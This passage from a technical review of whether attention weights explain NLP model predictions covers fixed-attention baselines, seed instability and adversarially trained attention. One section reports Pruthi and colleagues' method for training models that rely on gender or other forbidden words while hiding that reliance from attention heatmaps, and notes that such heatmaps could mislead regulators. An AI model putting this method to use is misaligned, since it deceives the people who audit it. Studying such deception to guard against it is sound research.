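| bAbI, three facts | 92.8 | −48.4 | −62.1 | −49.9 | −62.2 | −66.7 |
| Multi30k (BLEU) | 31.3 | −10.4 | −29.4 | −10.1 | −29.4 | −29.7 |
| News Commentary (BLEU) | 12.6 | −8.7 | −11.8 | −8.8 | −11.9 | −12.1 |

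On IMDb, a model trained with uniform weights loses 0.8 points, but a normally trained model loses 6.3 when uniform weights replace its own. The trained model therefore relies on learned attention even though the task can be done without it. A net loss of 6.3 points means that at least 63 reviews in every thousand went from right to wrong. Yelp shows the same pattern. On AG News both losses are under one point, which supports Wiegreffe and Pinter's decision to drop that dataset more strongly than the baseline alone does.

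The 6-point drop at test time shows that the model's output depends on its attention weights, even if some of the drop arises because the output layer receives averages unlike those in training. That possibility is a version of the objection that attention weights should not be detached from the component that computes them.

Vashishth and colleagues read the single-text results differently, concluding that altering attention has little effect in text classification and that the weights there are not an explanation. Averaged over the four datasets and two attention mechanisms (one of which applies attention to words and then to sentences), accuracy fell by about 0.5 points when they trained with uniform weights and by 3.9 when they replaced learned weights with uniform ones after training. Their conclusion fits AG News much better than IMDb or Yelp. With the two-level mechanism, shuffling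 the weights lowered accuracy on Yelp by 10.7 points, from a starting accuracy of only 65.8.

### What the pair tasks test

Training with uniform weights still hurts performance far more on pair tasks and translation than on single texts. Vashishth and colleagues report an average relative loss of 49.5 per cent for pair tasks and 51.2 per cent for translation. For single texts they report 0.1 per cent, although the entries in their table average about 0.6 per cent.

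The pair models, however, have a feature that exaggerates the result. In SNLI the two texts are a premise and a hypothesis, and a separate recurrent encoder reads each. With the extra term for the second text, the score of the premise's word at position $t$ is

$$e_t = \mathbf{v}^{\top}\tanh(W_1\mathbf{h}^{x}_t + W_2\mathbf{h}^{y}_{\text{last}}),$$

where $\mathbf{h}^{x}_t$ is the hidden state at that word and $\mathbf{h}^{y}_{\text{last}}$ is the final hidden state of the hypothesis. The classifier then receives only the average $\sum_t \alpha_t\mathbf{h}^{x}_t$, in which every vector comes from the premise.

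In these models, the hypothesis can affect the answer only through the attention weights. Once these are uniform, the classifier has no information about the hypothesis and has to guess. Accuracy falls to 33.9 per cent on SNLI and 34.5 per cent on MultiNLI, which is about chance for three labels. Question answering has the same bottleneck, but the remaining text still narrows the range of likely answers, so accuracy stays above zero. These results show that the models depend on their attention weights, which matters for interpreting those weights, but they don't show that inference as a task needs attention. A fairer baseline would fix the weights in a model that also passes the hypothesis's vector directly to the classifier.

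Translation is a better test, because uniform weights leave the source sentence accessible. At each step, the decoder (the part that writes the translation) receives a weighted average of the source's hidden states. With uniform weights, that average is the same at every step, so the decoder can't focus on different source words as it writes. A model trained this way lost a third of its BLEU score on Multi30k and more than two thirds on News Commentary. The drops were almost identical with simpler dot-product attention.

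Vashishth and colleagues also compared how individual predictions changed when they erased the largest weight and when they erased a random one, as Serrano and Smith had done. The difference was generally small for single texts, even when the two weights differed greatly, but substantial for pairs of texts and translation. Shuffling the weights produced a similar pattern, and the result for single texts agreed with Jain and Wallace's.

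### Attention as a gate

The explanation that Vashishth and colleagues offer is that attention over a single text is really a gating unit, a component that multiplies each part of a signal by a number computed from that same signal. They take the standard form of a gate from earlier work on language modelling:

$$h(X) = f(X)\odot\sigma(g(X)).$$

Here $X$ is the input, $f$ transforms it, $g$ computes a score for each part, $\sigma$ turns the scores into values between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies part by part. This becomes attention when $X$ is the hidden states, $f$ leaves them unchanged, $g$ is the attention score $\mathbf{v}^{\top}\tanh(W\mathbf{h}_t+\mathbf{b})$, and a softmax replaces $\sigma$. Each hidden state $\mathbf{h}_t$ is then multiplied by its weight $\alpha_t$, and the sum is the usual weighted average.

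The score in a single-text model depends only on $\mathbf{h}_t$ and on parameters that are the same for every text. In a pair model the score also depends on the other text, and in translation it also depends on the decoder's state, so the same source word can get a large weight at one step and a small one at the next. Vashishth and colleagues argue that attention therefore does not reduce to a gate in pair tasks and translation. They infer from this that single-text weights "cannot be interpreted as attention" and do not reflect the model's reasoning.

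The algebra is sound, but it does not follow that the weights are unfaithful because they act as a gate. Replacing $\sigma$ with a softmax changes the gate somewhat, since each weight then depends on the scores at all the other positions. More importantly, a gate can be informative. If its value at some position is close to zero, that hidden state contributes almost nothing to the prediction, which is useful to know when trying to understand the prediction.

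What the gating view does explain is why a single-text model can be trained without attention at so little cost. For any attention weights,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_t \big(n\,\alpha_t\,\mathbf{h}_t\big) = \sum_t \alpha_t\mathbf{h}_t.$$

An encoder that produced $n\alpha_t\mathbf{h}_t$ instead of $\mathbf{h}_t$ would give the same prediction under uniform weights as the original gives under learned ones. A BiLSTM's hidden states must stay between −1 and 1, so it cannot enlarge them $n$ times, but it can shrink the unimportant ones instead. This multiplies the whole sum by a positive number, so its sign and the predicted class stay the same. The encoder processes the whole text, so it has the information it needs to do this. In the pair models, the premise encoder does not receive the hypothesis, so it cannot determine which words will matter. Attention is hard to replace when relevance depends on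 information that the encoder did not have.

### Transformers with fixed attention

In a transformer, attention happens inside the encoder, where each attention head computes a row of weights for every token (a word or piece of a word). A text of $n$ tokens therefore has an $n \times n$ matrix of weights per head, and a model has dozens or hundreds of heads. Vashishth and colleagues shuffled these weights in a fine-tuned BERT, a widely used pretrained transformer, and in a translation transformer, shuffling one more layer at each step. Performance fell substantially on all three kinds of task, including single-text classification. They point out that each weight in a transformer depends on two tokens, so the gating argument does not apply. Shuffling is a crude test here, though, because information can travel between positions in a transformer only through attention, so shuffling the weights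 damages all later computation.

Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, used a gentler replacement. For each head, they averaged the attention matrices over a set of unlabelled texts and used that average for every input, so tokens could still exchange information, but always in the same pattern. They left the pretrained model's other parameters unchanged and trained only a small classifier on top. Across BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, each in two sizes, replacing every head lowered scores by 8 per cent on average.

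The results behind that average differ greatly between tasks, as the scores for the smaller RoBERTa show. The last column gives scores for a version in which each token attends only to itself, so no information passes between positions inside the model.

| Task | Learned attention | Fixed average pattern | No exchange between tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA: is a sentence grammatical | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.04 |
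| MRPC: are two sentences paraphrases | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| SST-2: sentiment of a sentence | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| MNLI: inference on a sentence pair | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Finding names in a text | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| Parts of speech | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.87 |

The score for judging grammar falls the most, by a third, while the score for labelling parts of speech doesn't fall. On MNLI, the same inference task as MultiNLI, the recurrent pair model fell to chance under uniform weights. RoBERTa still scores 0.69 there with fixed patterns and 0.63 with no exchange of information, because the classifier on top still receives vectors from both sentences. The recurrent model's collapse was therefore largely due to its architecture.

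When Hassid and colleagues replaced only half the heads, choosing those that depended least on the input in a preliminary training run, scores barely changed and sometimes rose. They suggest that explanations drawn from attention matrices might not be crucial to these models' success. If a head's fixed average works just as well, its heatmap could be the same for every text without affecting the results, so it cannot explain why one review came out negative and another positive. But the models that performed best with their own attention also lost the most without it, so the 8 per cent may understate how much stronger models depend on attention. The experiments also did not cover models fine-tuned for a task, which is how people usually used these encoders.

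More recent work trains transformers with fixed attention from the start, as Wiegreffe and Pinter did with the BiLSTM. In *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) gave each attention head a fixed random matrix and trained the rest of the model. When classifying Yelp reviews as positive or negative, this model scored 92.56 per cent, compared with 90.55 for the standard transformer. They also tested a retrieval task, in which the model reads up to 30 pairs of symbols followed by the first member of one pair, and has to produce the second. Here the random-attention model scored 11.24 per cent and the standard transformer 100, because the relevant position changes from one input to the next and no fixed pattern can locate it. Dong and colleagues propose using this kind of model as a "litmus test" for whether a task requires reasoning over the particular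 context.

They also tried a version that separates learned attention from attention that varies with the input. It keeps the usual mechanism but leaves the matrices that compute the attention scores at their random starting values. The weights still change with the text because the vectors that go into those matrices do. This version scored 97 per cent on retrieval. The task needs attention that responds to the input, and training the other parts of the model is enough to make such attention useful.

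Sentiment classification seems to need learned attention about the least of any task, which is a problem for a debate that relied so heavily on film reviews. Predicting the next word needs it more. Xue, Moosavi and Aletras (2025), in *Deconstructing Attention*, trained language models of 500 million parameters whose attention matrices were the same for every input. Averaged over seven tests of language understanding, their accuracy was 48 to 50 per cent, against 51.9 for the standard model and about 40 for guessing. But on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's final word, it was about 1 per cent, against 22.9 for the standard model. Using standard attention in every second layer brought LAMBADA accuracy back to between 20 and 22 per cent. The fixed layers also contributed to these mixed models, because accuracy fell to chance when Xue and colleagues removed them.

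Language models can also come to rely on learned attention that they could have done without. Li, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, selected the quarter of heads whose attention varied least between inputs and replaced each head's weights with its average pattern. They measured the effect by perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting the next token. In a model of 124 million parameters, replacing the weights between 25 and 60 per cent of the way through training raised perplexity by about 0.7 per cent, while replacing them after training raised it by 8.2 per cent. At one billion parameters, replacing them at the midpoint of training raised perplexity by 0.5 per cent.

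Choosing heads at random nearly doubled the drop in performance, so the heads clearly differ in how much their response to the input matters. Yet even the quarter that varied least mattered to the finished model, which had no further training to help it adapt. Because a heatmap comes from a finished model, the 8.2 per cent figure is more relevant for judging whether the weights it shows affect performance.

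## Retraining the model: random seeds and adversarially trained attention

A model's predictions can depend on its attention weights even if another model would make the same predictions with very different weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter looked for these alternative models by retraining the whole BiLSTM classifier. They changed only the random seed in one experiment, and in another they changed the loss function to reward attention unlike the base model's. Jain and Wallace had instead put alternative weights into a model that was already trained. In the retrained models, a trained attention component computes every weight, so the objection that attention is not a primitive does not apply to them.

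### Eight runs of the same model

A random seed is the number a computer uses to generate the random choices in training, such as the starting values of the parameters and the order of the training texts. Two runs that differ only in their seed usually reach about the same accuracy but end with different parameters.

Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight models from different seeds to find out how much attention varies when nobody is trying to change it. For each test text, they measured the JSD between the base model's attention weights and those of the retrained models. They grouped the texts by label and by the size of the base model's largest attention weight, as Jain and Wallace had done for their adversarial search, so that readers could compare the two sets of results. By this standard, adversarial attention weights are remarkable only if they differ from the base model's by more than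 they would after a change of seed.

On SST, the attention weights hardly changed with the random seed, so a large JSD there is unusual. On Diabetes, the retrained models often gave very different weights for records without the diagnosis. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore conclude that the large JSDs Jain and Wallace found for those records are less impressive than they seem.

The way attention learns probably accounts for much of this. Let $s_t$ be the token score at position $t$ and $z=\sum_k\alpha_k s_k$ the number that goes into the output function. If training changes the attention score $e_t$ slightly, $z$ changes at the rate

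$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial e_t} = \alpha_t\,(s_t - z).$$

In the earlier invented discharge summary, "diabetic" had a token score of 6 and a weight of 0.8, every other word had a score of −4, and $z$ was 4. The rate at "diabetic" is 0.8 × 2, or 1.6, so training on such records pushes attention towards that word whatever the seed. In a record where every word has a score of −4, $z$ is also −4 and every rate is zero. Training on that record doesn't favour any set of weights over another, so the weights depend on the starting values and on what the model learned from other texts.

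### Two readings of the variation between seeds

Wiegreffe and Pinter use the variation between seeds as a baseline for judging the adversarial results. If retraining with a different seed already changes the attention weights on some text by a JSD of 0.5, we learn little from an adversarial search that reaches 0.6.

The same variation can also count against the heatmap. If a doctor sees certain words shaded in a record classed as not diabetic, a different seed would have shaded other words without changing the classification. Wiegreffe and Pinter's 2019 slides already include the premise that attention might be bad for explanation if trained models can vary in their attention while giving similar predictions. That premise also applies to ordinary training runs with different seeds. Jain and Wiegreffe concede the point in their joint talk of 2023. They give a second interpretation of a result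 that the 2019 slides had presented as support for attention, which is that the differences in prediction are small and the variation between seeds is high. On that interpretation, the result "does not support use of attention weights for faithful explanation".

The right reading depends on what the heatmap is for. If it is meant to show how one particular model reached its prediction, another model can have a different heatmap, because the two may reason differently. But if it is meant to show which phrases in hospital records indicate a disease, the differences are a problem, because the answer would change with the seed. For the negative Diabetes records, even using the heatmap to explain one model is doubtful. Jain and Wallace greatly changed a single trained model's attention weights on those records without changing its output, so the weights mattered little to that model's predictions.

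Madhyastha and Jain (2019) made this instability the subject of *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*. (This is Rishabh Jain, not Sarthak Jain.) They trained ten models from different seeds on each of seven datasets, using both BiLSTMs and convolutional networks, whose encoders cover only a few neighbouring words. In one example, two convolutional models classify a film review correctly and confidently while attending to completely different words. On average, 40 to 60 per cent of the most important words differed between seeds. Attention varied more in the BiLSTMs than in the convolutional networks, and the Diabetes task was the least stable, as it was for Wiegreffe and Pinter. Tests with 100 seeds on three of the datasets gave similar patterns.

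One of their measures is the Jaccard distance between the sets of most heavily weighted words in two runs. It is one minus the proportion of distinct words across the two sets that appear in both. In a 20-word sentence, the top fifth is four words. If two runs share three of them, the sets contain five distinct words between them, and the distance is 1 − 3/5, or 40 per cent.

Madhyastha and Jain found instability similar to that of attention in gradient scores and in LIME, an attribution method that fits a simple linear model to the classifier's predictions on altered copies of the text. This supports the view that the retrained models reach their predictions in different ways, since all three methods would be unlikely to change together if the models worked alike. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because Madhyastha and Jain, unlike Jain and Wallace, let their gradients pass through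 the attention component, so some of the instability in attention carries over to the gradient scores. LIME also picks its altered copies at random, which adds variation of its own.

Madhyastha and Jain also propose a remedy, which is to average the model's parameters during training. After each batch of texts, the method updates a running average of all the parameters,

$$\bar{W} \leftarrow \bar{W} + \frac{W-\bar{W}}{k+1},$$

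where $W$ is the current set of parameters and $k$ counts the batches so far. At the end of each pass through the training data, the average replaces the model's own parameters, and training continues from there. A variant updates the average only after steps that changed the parameters more than recent steps did.

For the convolutional networks, averaging reduced the standard deviation of accuracy across seeds by 72 per cent on average. On Diabetes it fell from 2.26 points to 0.25, although mean accuracy also fell, from 87.4 to 85.9 per cent. The reduction for BiLSTMs, calculated from the reported figures, was smaller, at about 55 per cent. Attention also became more consistent, and in one comparison the average divergence between runs fell by about 60 per cent. This consistency makes a heatmap more reproducible but is not evidence of faithfulness, since a method that shaded the first word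 of every text would also be perfectly consistent.

Transformers raise a further difficulty because they have many attention heads, and a new seed can change which head does a given job. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, studied how small language models work out the meaning of ambiguous words, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". They used Pythia, a family of models whose developers published copies from many points in training. The smallest model, with 14 million parameters, also has nine further runs with different seeds. Rivière and Trott tracked how strongly each head attended from the ambiguous word to the word that settles its meaning, and how well the model's vectors for the ambiguous word predicted people's judgements of whether two uses were related.

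Development was very similar in all nine runs. Attention to the deciding word changed most between training steps 1,000 and 2,000, and the model's ability to separate meanings changed sharply at about the same time. But the head that attended most strongly to the deciding word emerged in layer 3 in about half the runs and in layer 4 in the others. Comparing the same numbered head across runs would therefore make attention seem less stable than it is. A BiLSTM classifier has only one attention component, so mismatched heads cannot explain the variation on Diabetes.

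### How the adversary learns

A change of seed shows what ordinary training happens to produce. To find out what the architecture permits, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a second model to imitate the base model's predictions while attending to different words. For each text, the loss that training tries to minimise is

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{TVD}(\hat{y}_a,\hat{y}_b) - \lambda\,\text{KL}[\alpha_a\,\|\,\alpha_b],$$

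where $a$ stands for the adversary and $b$ for the base model. The first term penalises a change in the prediction. The second rewards a difference in attention, and the number $\lambda$ sets how much that difference is worth.

Consider a training step on a text of three words. The base model, whose parameters no longer change, gives a probability of 0.93 for the positive class with weights (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). The adversary reads the same text and gives 0.91 with weights (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). The TVD is 0.02, and the KL divergence is

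$$0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.8} + 0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{0.1} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.1} \approx 0.157.$$

With $\lambda$ at 0.0008, the loss is 0.02 − 0.0008 × 0.157, or about 0.0199. The optimiser computes how the sum of this loss over a small batch of texts depends on each of the adversary's parameters, then adjusts them all slightly to lower that sum. The loss doesn't use the correct label, so the adversary also learns to copy the base model's mistakes.

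At this value of $\lambda$, a small shift in attention does little to lower the adversary's loss. If it moved to weights of (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), the KL divergence would rise to 1.46, and the KL term would lower the loss by about another 0.001. The total loss would fall only if the shift changed the prediction by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The reduction from the KL term can be larger in a long text. KL divergence has no upper bound, unlike JSD, and for given base weights it is largest when the adversary puts all its attention on the word that the base model weighted least. If that weight is 0.0001, the divergence is ln 10,000, or 9.2, which is enough to offset a TVD of 0.0074.

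The loss therefore favours putting all the attention on a single negligible word. When Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) trained such an adversary on short biographies in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, nearly all of its attention went to one uninformative word in most examples. The film review that Wiegreffe and Pinter print shows a milder case. It includes the words "brilliant and moving performances", and every model scores it above 0.998. The search run on this review alone put all the attention on one arbitrary word, while the trained adversary gave several words attention weights above 0.1.

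The adversarial model is much more constrained than Jain and Wallace's per-text search, because a single set of parameters must produce the attention weights for every text. Wiegreffe and Pinter then evaluate the model on test texts with those parameters fixed.

### What the adversaries achieved

For each dataset, the table gives the adversary with the highest F1 score among those whose average JSD from the base model was at least 0.4. The last column gives the TVD for a model trained with $\lambda$ set to zero, which only has to imitate the base model's predictions.

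| Dataset | λ | F1, base model | F1, adversary | Average JSD | Average TVD | Average TVD, imitation only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.0002 | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.409 | 0.015 | 0.012 |
| Anemia | 0.0005 | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.481 | 0.017 | 0.008 |
| SST | 0.000525 | 0.831 | 0.823 | 0.514 | 0.036 | 0.032 |
| IMDb | 0.0008 | 0.902 | 0.906 | 0.405 | 0.014 | 0.011 |

Moving 58 per cent of the attention to words that the base model ignored, and leaving the rest where it was, gives a JSD of 0.405. The IMDb adversary's attention differs from the base model's by about that much, yet its predicted probabilities differ by only 1.4 percentage points on average and its F1 score is no lower. The model trained only to imitate the base model already differs by 1.1 points, so most of the 1.4 points is not due to the change in attention.

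These models supply what Wiegreffe and Pinter had said was missing, a trained model that produces the alternative weights by itself across a whole dataset. They acknowledge that they have confirmed the existence of adversarial attention in some classification tasks, as Jain and Wallace had supposed, and that this should give pause to anyone looking for the one true explanation in a heatmap. (The adversary's weights mostly did badly when they transferred them to a model that reads words in isolation.)

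To judge how easily attention can change without affecting the predictions, Wiegreffe and Pinter plot the average TVD against the average JSD for every value of $\lambda$ they tried. A convex curve, flat at first and then steeper, means that attention can change a lot before the predictions change much, which supports Jain and Wallace. If the curve is concave, it rises steeply from the start, so even a small change in attention has a large effect on the predictions. This supports the use of attention as a faithful explanation.

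Most of the curves are convex. On IMDb, raising the JSD from 0.043 to 0.405 adds only 0.003 to the TVD. Raising it further to 0.615 adds another 0.008, and the short remaining step to 0.691 adds 0.016. The TVD rises steeply only when the adversary's attention has to move away from nearly every word that the base model uses. On Diabetes, the F1 score then falls to 0.643, below the 0.706 of the model with uniform weights.

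Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that these shapes support the claim that attention is easy to manipulate, but they call the results of Jain and Wallace's earlier search "a considerable exaggeration". For many texts, that search reached a JSD close to 0.69 while keeping the TVD within 0.01. At that JSD, the trained adversaries have an average TVD of 0.038 on IMDb and 0.067 on Diabetes.

Part of this gap arises because a trained adversary has to learn to imitate the base model and does so imperfectly on new texts. Jain and Wallace's search began with no difference in the predictions because it kept the base model's encoder and output layer. On three of the four datasets, the model trained only to imitate already has a TVD above 0.01. The increase from that model's TVD is a fairer measure of how much moving attention changes the predictions, and it is between 0.003 and 0.009 up to a JSD of 0.4 or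 0.5.

On SST, the adversary could raise the JSD to almost any level without losing accuracy. With $\lambda$ at 0.01, the JSD is 0.624 and the F1 score 0.821. The model with uniform weights was an even better adversary, because its predictions stayed closer to the base model's than those of trained adversaries with a similar JSD. Yet SST was the task on which attention hardly changed between seeds, so stable attention does not establish exclusivity.

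The positive Diabetes cases are the clearest exception. Their curve was close to concave, as Wiegreffe and Pinter had expected for records in which a few words determine the diagnosis. Only 319 of the 1,614 test records are positive, so the averages for the whole dataset mostly describe records in which attention can change with little effect on the prediction. An adversary could therefore reach a JSD of 0.409 overall while barely changing attention on the positive cases. Attention is thus hard to replace in the same cases under both the trained adversary and the per-text search.

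The shape of a curve is a rough criterion, though, because it depends only on how the difference in predictions changes with distance. A curve can be convex even when the difference is too large overall for the adversary to be useful, or concave even when the difference is negligible throughout. In later slides, Jain and Wiegreffe raise the second possibility by pointing out that these differences are small. Jain and Wallace set a limit of 0.01 for their search on classification tasks, but Wiegreffe and Pinter do not say how large a TVD has to be before two models count as making different predictions.

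### How much the experiment can support

Some of the figures are fragile. For SST, Wiegreffe and Pinter chose the best point in training by the loss on the test texts, which makes the adversary look somewhat better than it would on new texts. They also picked the adversaries in the table by their test scores, but this hardly matters on IMDb, where every adversary with a JSD of up to 0.615 has an F1 score between 0.902 and 0.907.

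"Attention is not not Explanation" reports a single result for each value of $\lambda$ and no spread across seeds, although the experiment is partly about how much seeds matter. On SST, raising $\lambda$ from 0.00052 to 0.000525 increases the JSD from 0.150 to 0.514, but raising $\lambda$ again to 0.000535 reduces the JSD to 0.420. A one per cent change in $\lambda$ should not have such an effect, so some of the points on the curve probably reflect chance. The broader pattern is that attention can at first move away from the original with little change in the predictions, while moving it further changes them much more. On IMDb and the hospital tasks, this difference is much larger than the noise.

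Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, repeated the protocol and found it hard to draw conclusions from. One of their objections is that an adversary trained to copy the base model's mistakes will tend to use the same patterns in the data, and so end up with similar attention. If they are right, the protocol underestimates how much attention can differ among equally accurate models. But exclusivity concerns explanations of the same prediction, so the adversary has to match the base model's output on each text, including its mistakes.

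Their other objection is that a high JSD may mean either that the adversary attends to irrelevant words or that it has found other words that also justify the label. This objection is harder to answer because telling the two cases apart requires annotations of the relevant words in each text, which most of the datasets lack.

Tutek and Šnajder also say the reply found that training seldom arrives at adversarial weights, even with a loss designed to produce them. The results in the table do not fit that summary. On all four datasets, the adversaries moved far from the base model's attention with little loss in performance, though they did not reach the extreme distances of the per-text search.

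The experiment covers four binary tasks and one architecture, a single-layer BiLSTM with additive attention. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports an attempt to extend the protocol to question answering and natural language inference, where it did not produce different attention. This may mean that attention is harder to replace in those tasks. In the pair models examined earlier, the second text could influence the answer only through the attention weights, which would make it hard for an adversary to change the weights without changing the answer. Alternatively, the training may have failed to find different attention weights that do exist.

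### Attention trained to hide what a model uses

Pruthi and colleagues trained attention for a different purpose. Their question was whether somebody could build a model that relies on certain words, such as "he" and "she", while giving them almost no attention. They call these the impermissible words, and add a penalty to the ordinary loss:

$$\mathcal{R} = -\lambda\ln\Big(1-\sum_{t\in I}\alpha_t\Big),$$

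where $I$ is the set of positions that hold impermissible words. If those words receive half the attention, the penalty is $0.69\lambda$. If they receive 1 per cent it is only $0.01\lambda$, and it grows without limit as their share approaches 100 per cent. The method needs no base model to imitate. The model learns from the correct labels as usual and is free to attend to any of the other words.

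They tested it on four classification tasks in which the impermissible words help or are indispensable:

- telling physicians from surgeons in short biographies, with data altered so that gender is a useful clue;
- identifying a person's gender from a biography, where the labels came from the pronouns themselves;
- judging the sentiment of a film review followed by an unrelated sentence from Wikipedia, with the whole review impermissible;
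- predicting admission to graduate school from reference letters, with the student's rank and percentile impermissible.

The table compares ordinary training with training under the penalty at $\lambda=1$. All figures are percentages. "Share" is the attention on impermissible words, which for BERT means the largest amount from any head.

| Task | Model | Accuracy without the words | Accuracy, ordinary | Share, ordinary | Accuracy, penalised | Share, penalised |
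|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | BiLSTM | 93.3 | 96.4 | 50.3 | 96.7 | under 0.01 |
| Occupation | BERT | 95.0 | 97.2 | 99.7 | 97.4 | under 0.001 |
| Gender | BiLSTM | 63.3 | 100 | 96.8 | 100 | under 0.000001 |
| Gender | BERT | 72.8 | 100 | 99.7 | 99.8 | under 0.0001 |
| Sentiment | BiLSTM | 49.1 | 76.9 | 77.7 | 61.0 | 0.07 |
| Sentiment | BERT | 50.4 | 90.8 | 96.2 | 90.2 | under 0.001 |
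| Admission | BiLSTM | 74.7 | 77.5 | 4.9 | 74.2 | under 0.01 |
| Admission | BERT | 68.2 | 74.7 | 28.9 | 75.9 | under 0.01 |

If a penalised model is clearly more accurate than a model trained without the words, it must still be using them. BERT is clearly more accurate on all four tasks. The BiLSTM loses 16 points on sentiment. Pruthi and colleagues treat this as the only exception and attribute it to the model having too few parameters. On admissions, though, the BiLSTM's accuracy also drops to the level of a model trained without the rank and percentile. With a weaker penalty it keeps most of its accuracy, but the share of attention on them falls only from 4.9 to 3.9 per cent.

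Pruthi and colleagues modified BERT so that impermissible words and other words could not exchange information inside the encoder. Only the classification token, a special position whose final vector goes to the output layer, could attend to both groups, and the penalty applied to the attention from that token. Without the block, information about the impermissible words could have reached the other positions, which would have made low attention to them easier to achieve.

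Such leakage occurs in the BiLSTM. After training the penalised gender model, Pruthi and colleagues set the attention on every pronoun to zero, and the model still classified over 99 per cent of the biographies correctly, because the recurrent encoder had already carried the information to neighbouring hidden states. A simpler model, which applies attention directly to word embeddings, cannot pass information between positions in this way, and its accuracy fell to about 50 per cent after the same change. It had instead learned much longer vectors for the pronouns, which can offset small attention weights. A position with a weight of 0.008 and a token score of 500 still contributes 4 to the output, but a heatmap shows only the weight.

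The method also worked outside classification. In an artificial task that requires swapping neighbouring symbols, each output symbol depends on one known input position. Under the penalty, the attention on the correct position fell from 94.5 to 0.03 per cent, while accuracy was 99.8 per cent. English–German translation was harder to manipulate. A light penalty cut the attention on the matching source words from 20.6 to 7.0 per cent and lowered the BLEU score from 24.4 to 23.7, but a strong penalty lowered the score to 20.6. Depending on the seed, models avoided the penalty by attending one or two positions away from the correct one or by putting all their attention on the first hidden state.

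These results do not show that ordinary training produces deceptive attention, because Pruthi and colleagues built the deception into the loss. They matter most when the organisation that trained a model also supplies its heatmaps to a regulator, especially since people who saw the manipulated heatmaps did not suspect that the model had used gender. Wiegreffe and Pinter had defended attention by arguing that the model was trained to attend to the words it did. That is equally true of a model trained to hide its use of gender, so a regulator would also need to know the training loss.

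## Transferring attention weights to a model that reads words in isolation

The trained adversaries had very different attention weights from the base model but gave nearly the same predictions. In their remaining test, Wiegreffe and Pinter checked whether such alternative weights are as good as the base model's at picking out informative words. They imposed one model's attention weights on a simpler classifier that reads each word in isolation and measured how well that classifier did the task. They assumed that if attention is a faithful explanation, its weights "should work well in uncontextualized settings", as they wrote in their 2019 slides.

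### The word-level diagnostic

The test works as follows:

1. Train the BiLSTM classifier as usual and record the attention weights $g_1,\dots,g_n$ that it computes for each training and test text.
2. Build a second classifier without a BiLSTM. One layer turns each word's embedding $\mathbf{x}_t$ into a vector $\mathbf{u}_t=\tanh(W\mathbf{x}_t+\mathbf{b})$, so a word has the same vector in every text.
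3. Average these vectors using the recorded weights and pass the result to an output layer, $\hat{y}=\sigma(\boldsymbol{\theta}\cdot\sum_t g_t\mathbf{u}_t)$.
4. Train $W$, $\mathbf{b}$ and $\boldsymbol{\theta}$ on the training texts while the recorded weights stay fixed.
5. Classify the test texts, using the weights recorded for them, and compute the F1 score.

Wiegreffe and Pinter gave the word-level model the base model's attention weights, uniform weights and the weights of an adversary trained at $\lambda=0.001$. They also let the model learn its own weights. Jain and Wallace had found that attention closely tracked the importance scores in this last version, which has no recurrent encoder.

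The first four rows of the table give F1 scores for the word-level model. For comparison, the last two rows give the adversary's own F1 score and the score for labelling every text positive, which is calculated from the class sizes.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the word-level model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
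| BiLSTM (base model) | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |
| *The adversary itself* | 0.690 | 0.938 | 0.815 | 0.905 |
| *Every text labelled positive* | 0.330 | 0.777 | 0.666 | 0.665 |

On all four datasets, the word-level model performed better with the BiLSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself, and worst with uniform weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention weights are not arbitrary and "encode some measure of token importance which is not model-dependent". Because the adversaries' weights mostly transferred badly, they also conclude that trained attention captures a relationship between words and labels that an adversary cannot easily imitate.

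The word-level model scores higher with the BiLSTM's weights than with its own, by 0.054 on Diabetes and 0.017 on IMDb, but by only 0.011 on Anemia and 0.007 on SST. The SST gap amounts to about a dozen of the 1,725 test sentences, and Wiegreffe and Pinter report a single result for each setting. The ranking is the same on every dataset, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but only the Diabetes gap is large.

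The borrowed weights work better than weights the word-level model learns for itself, probably because the BiLSTM that produced them reads each word in context. When the word-level model computes its own attention, a word's score depends on that word alone, so "diabetic" outweighs "hospital" by the same factor in every record. A BiLSTM can give "diabetic" a large weight where it describes the patient and a small one where it describes the patient's mother. The word-level model cannot make that distinction, but it benefits from imposed weights that reflect it.

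Wiegreffe and Pinter's suggestion that attention matters more than the encoder on these datasets is doubtful. They base it on the word-level model with BiLSTM weights outperforming the BiLSTM trained with uniform weights. But a BiLSTM computed the imposed weights, so the word-level model still benefited from an encoder. A fairer comparison uses the word-level model with its own attention, which involves no BiLSTM. That model scores higher than the uniform BiLSTM on Anemia (0.920 against 0.899) and IMDb (0.888 against 0.879), and slightly lower on Diabetes and SST.

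### The adversaries' weights and the Anemia exception

With the adversaries' weights, the word-level model did worse on SST than if it had labelled every sentence positive, and on IMDb it did only a little better than that baseline. The adversaries were about as accurate as the base model on both tasks, so poor adversary accuracy does not explain these results.

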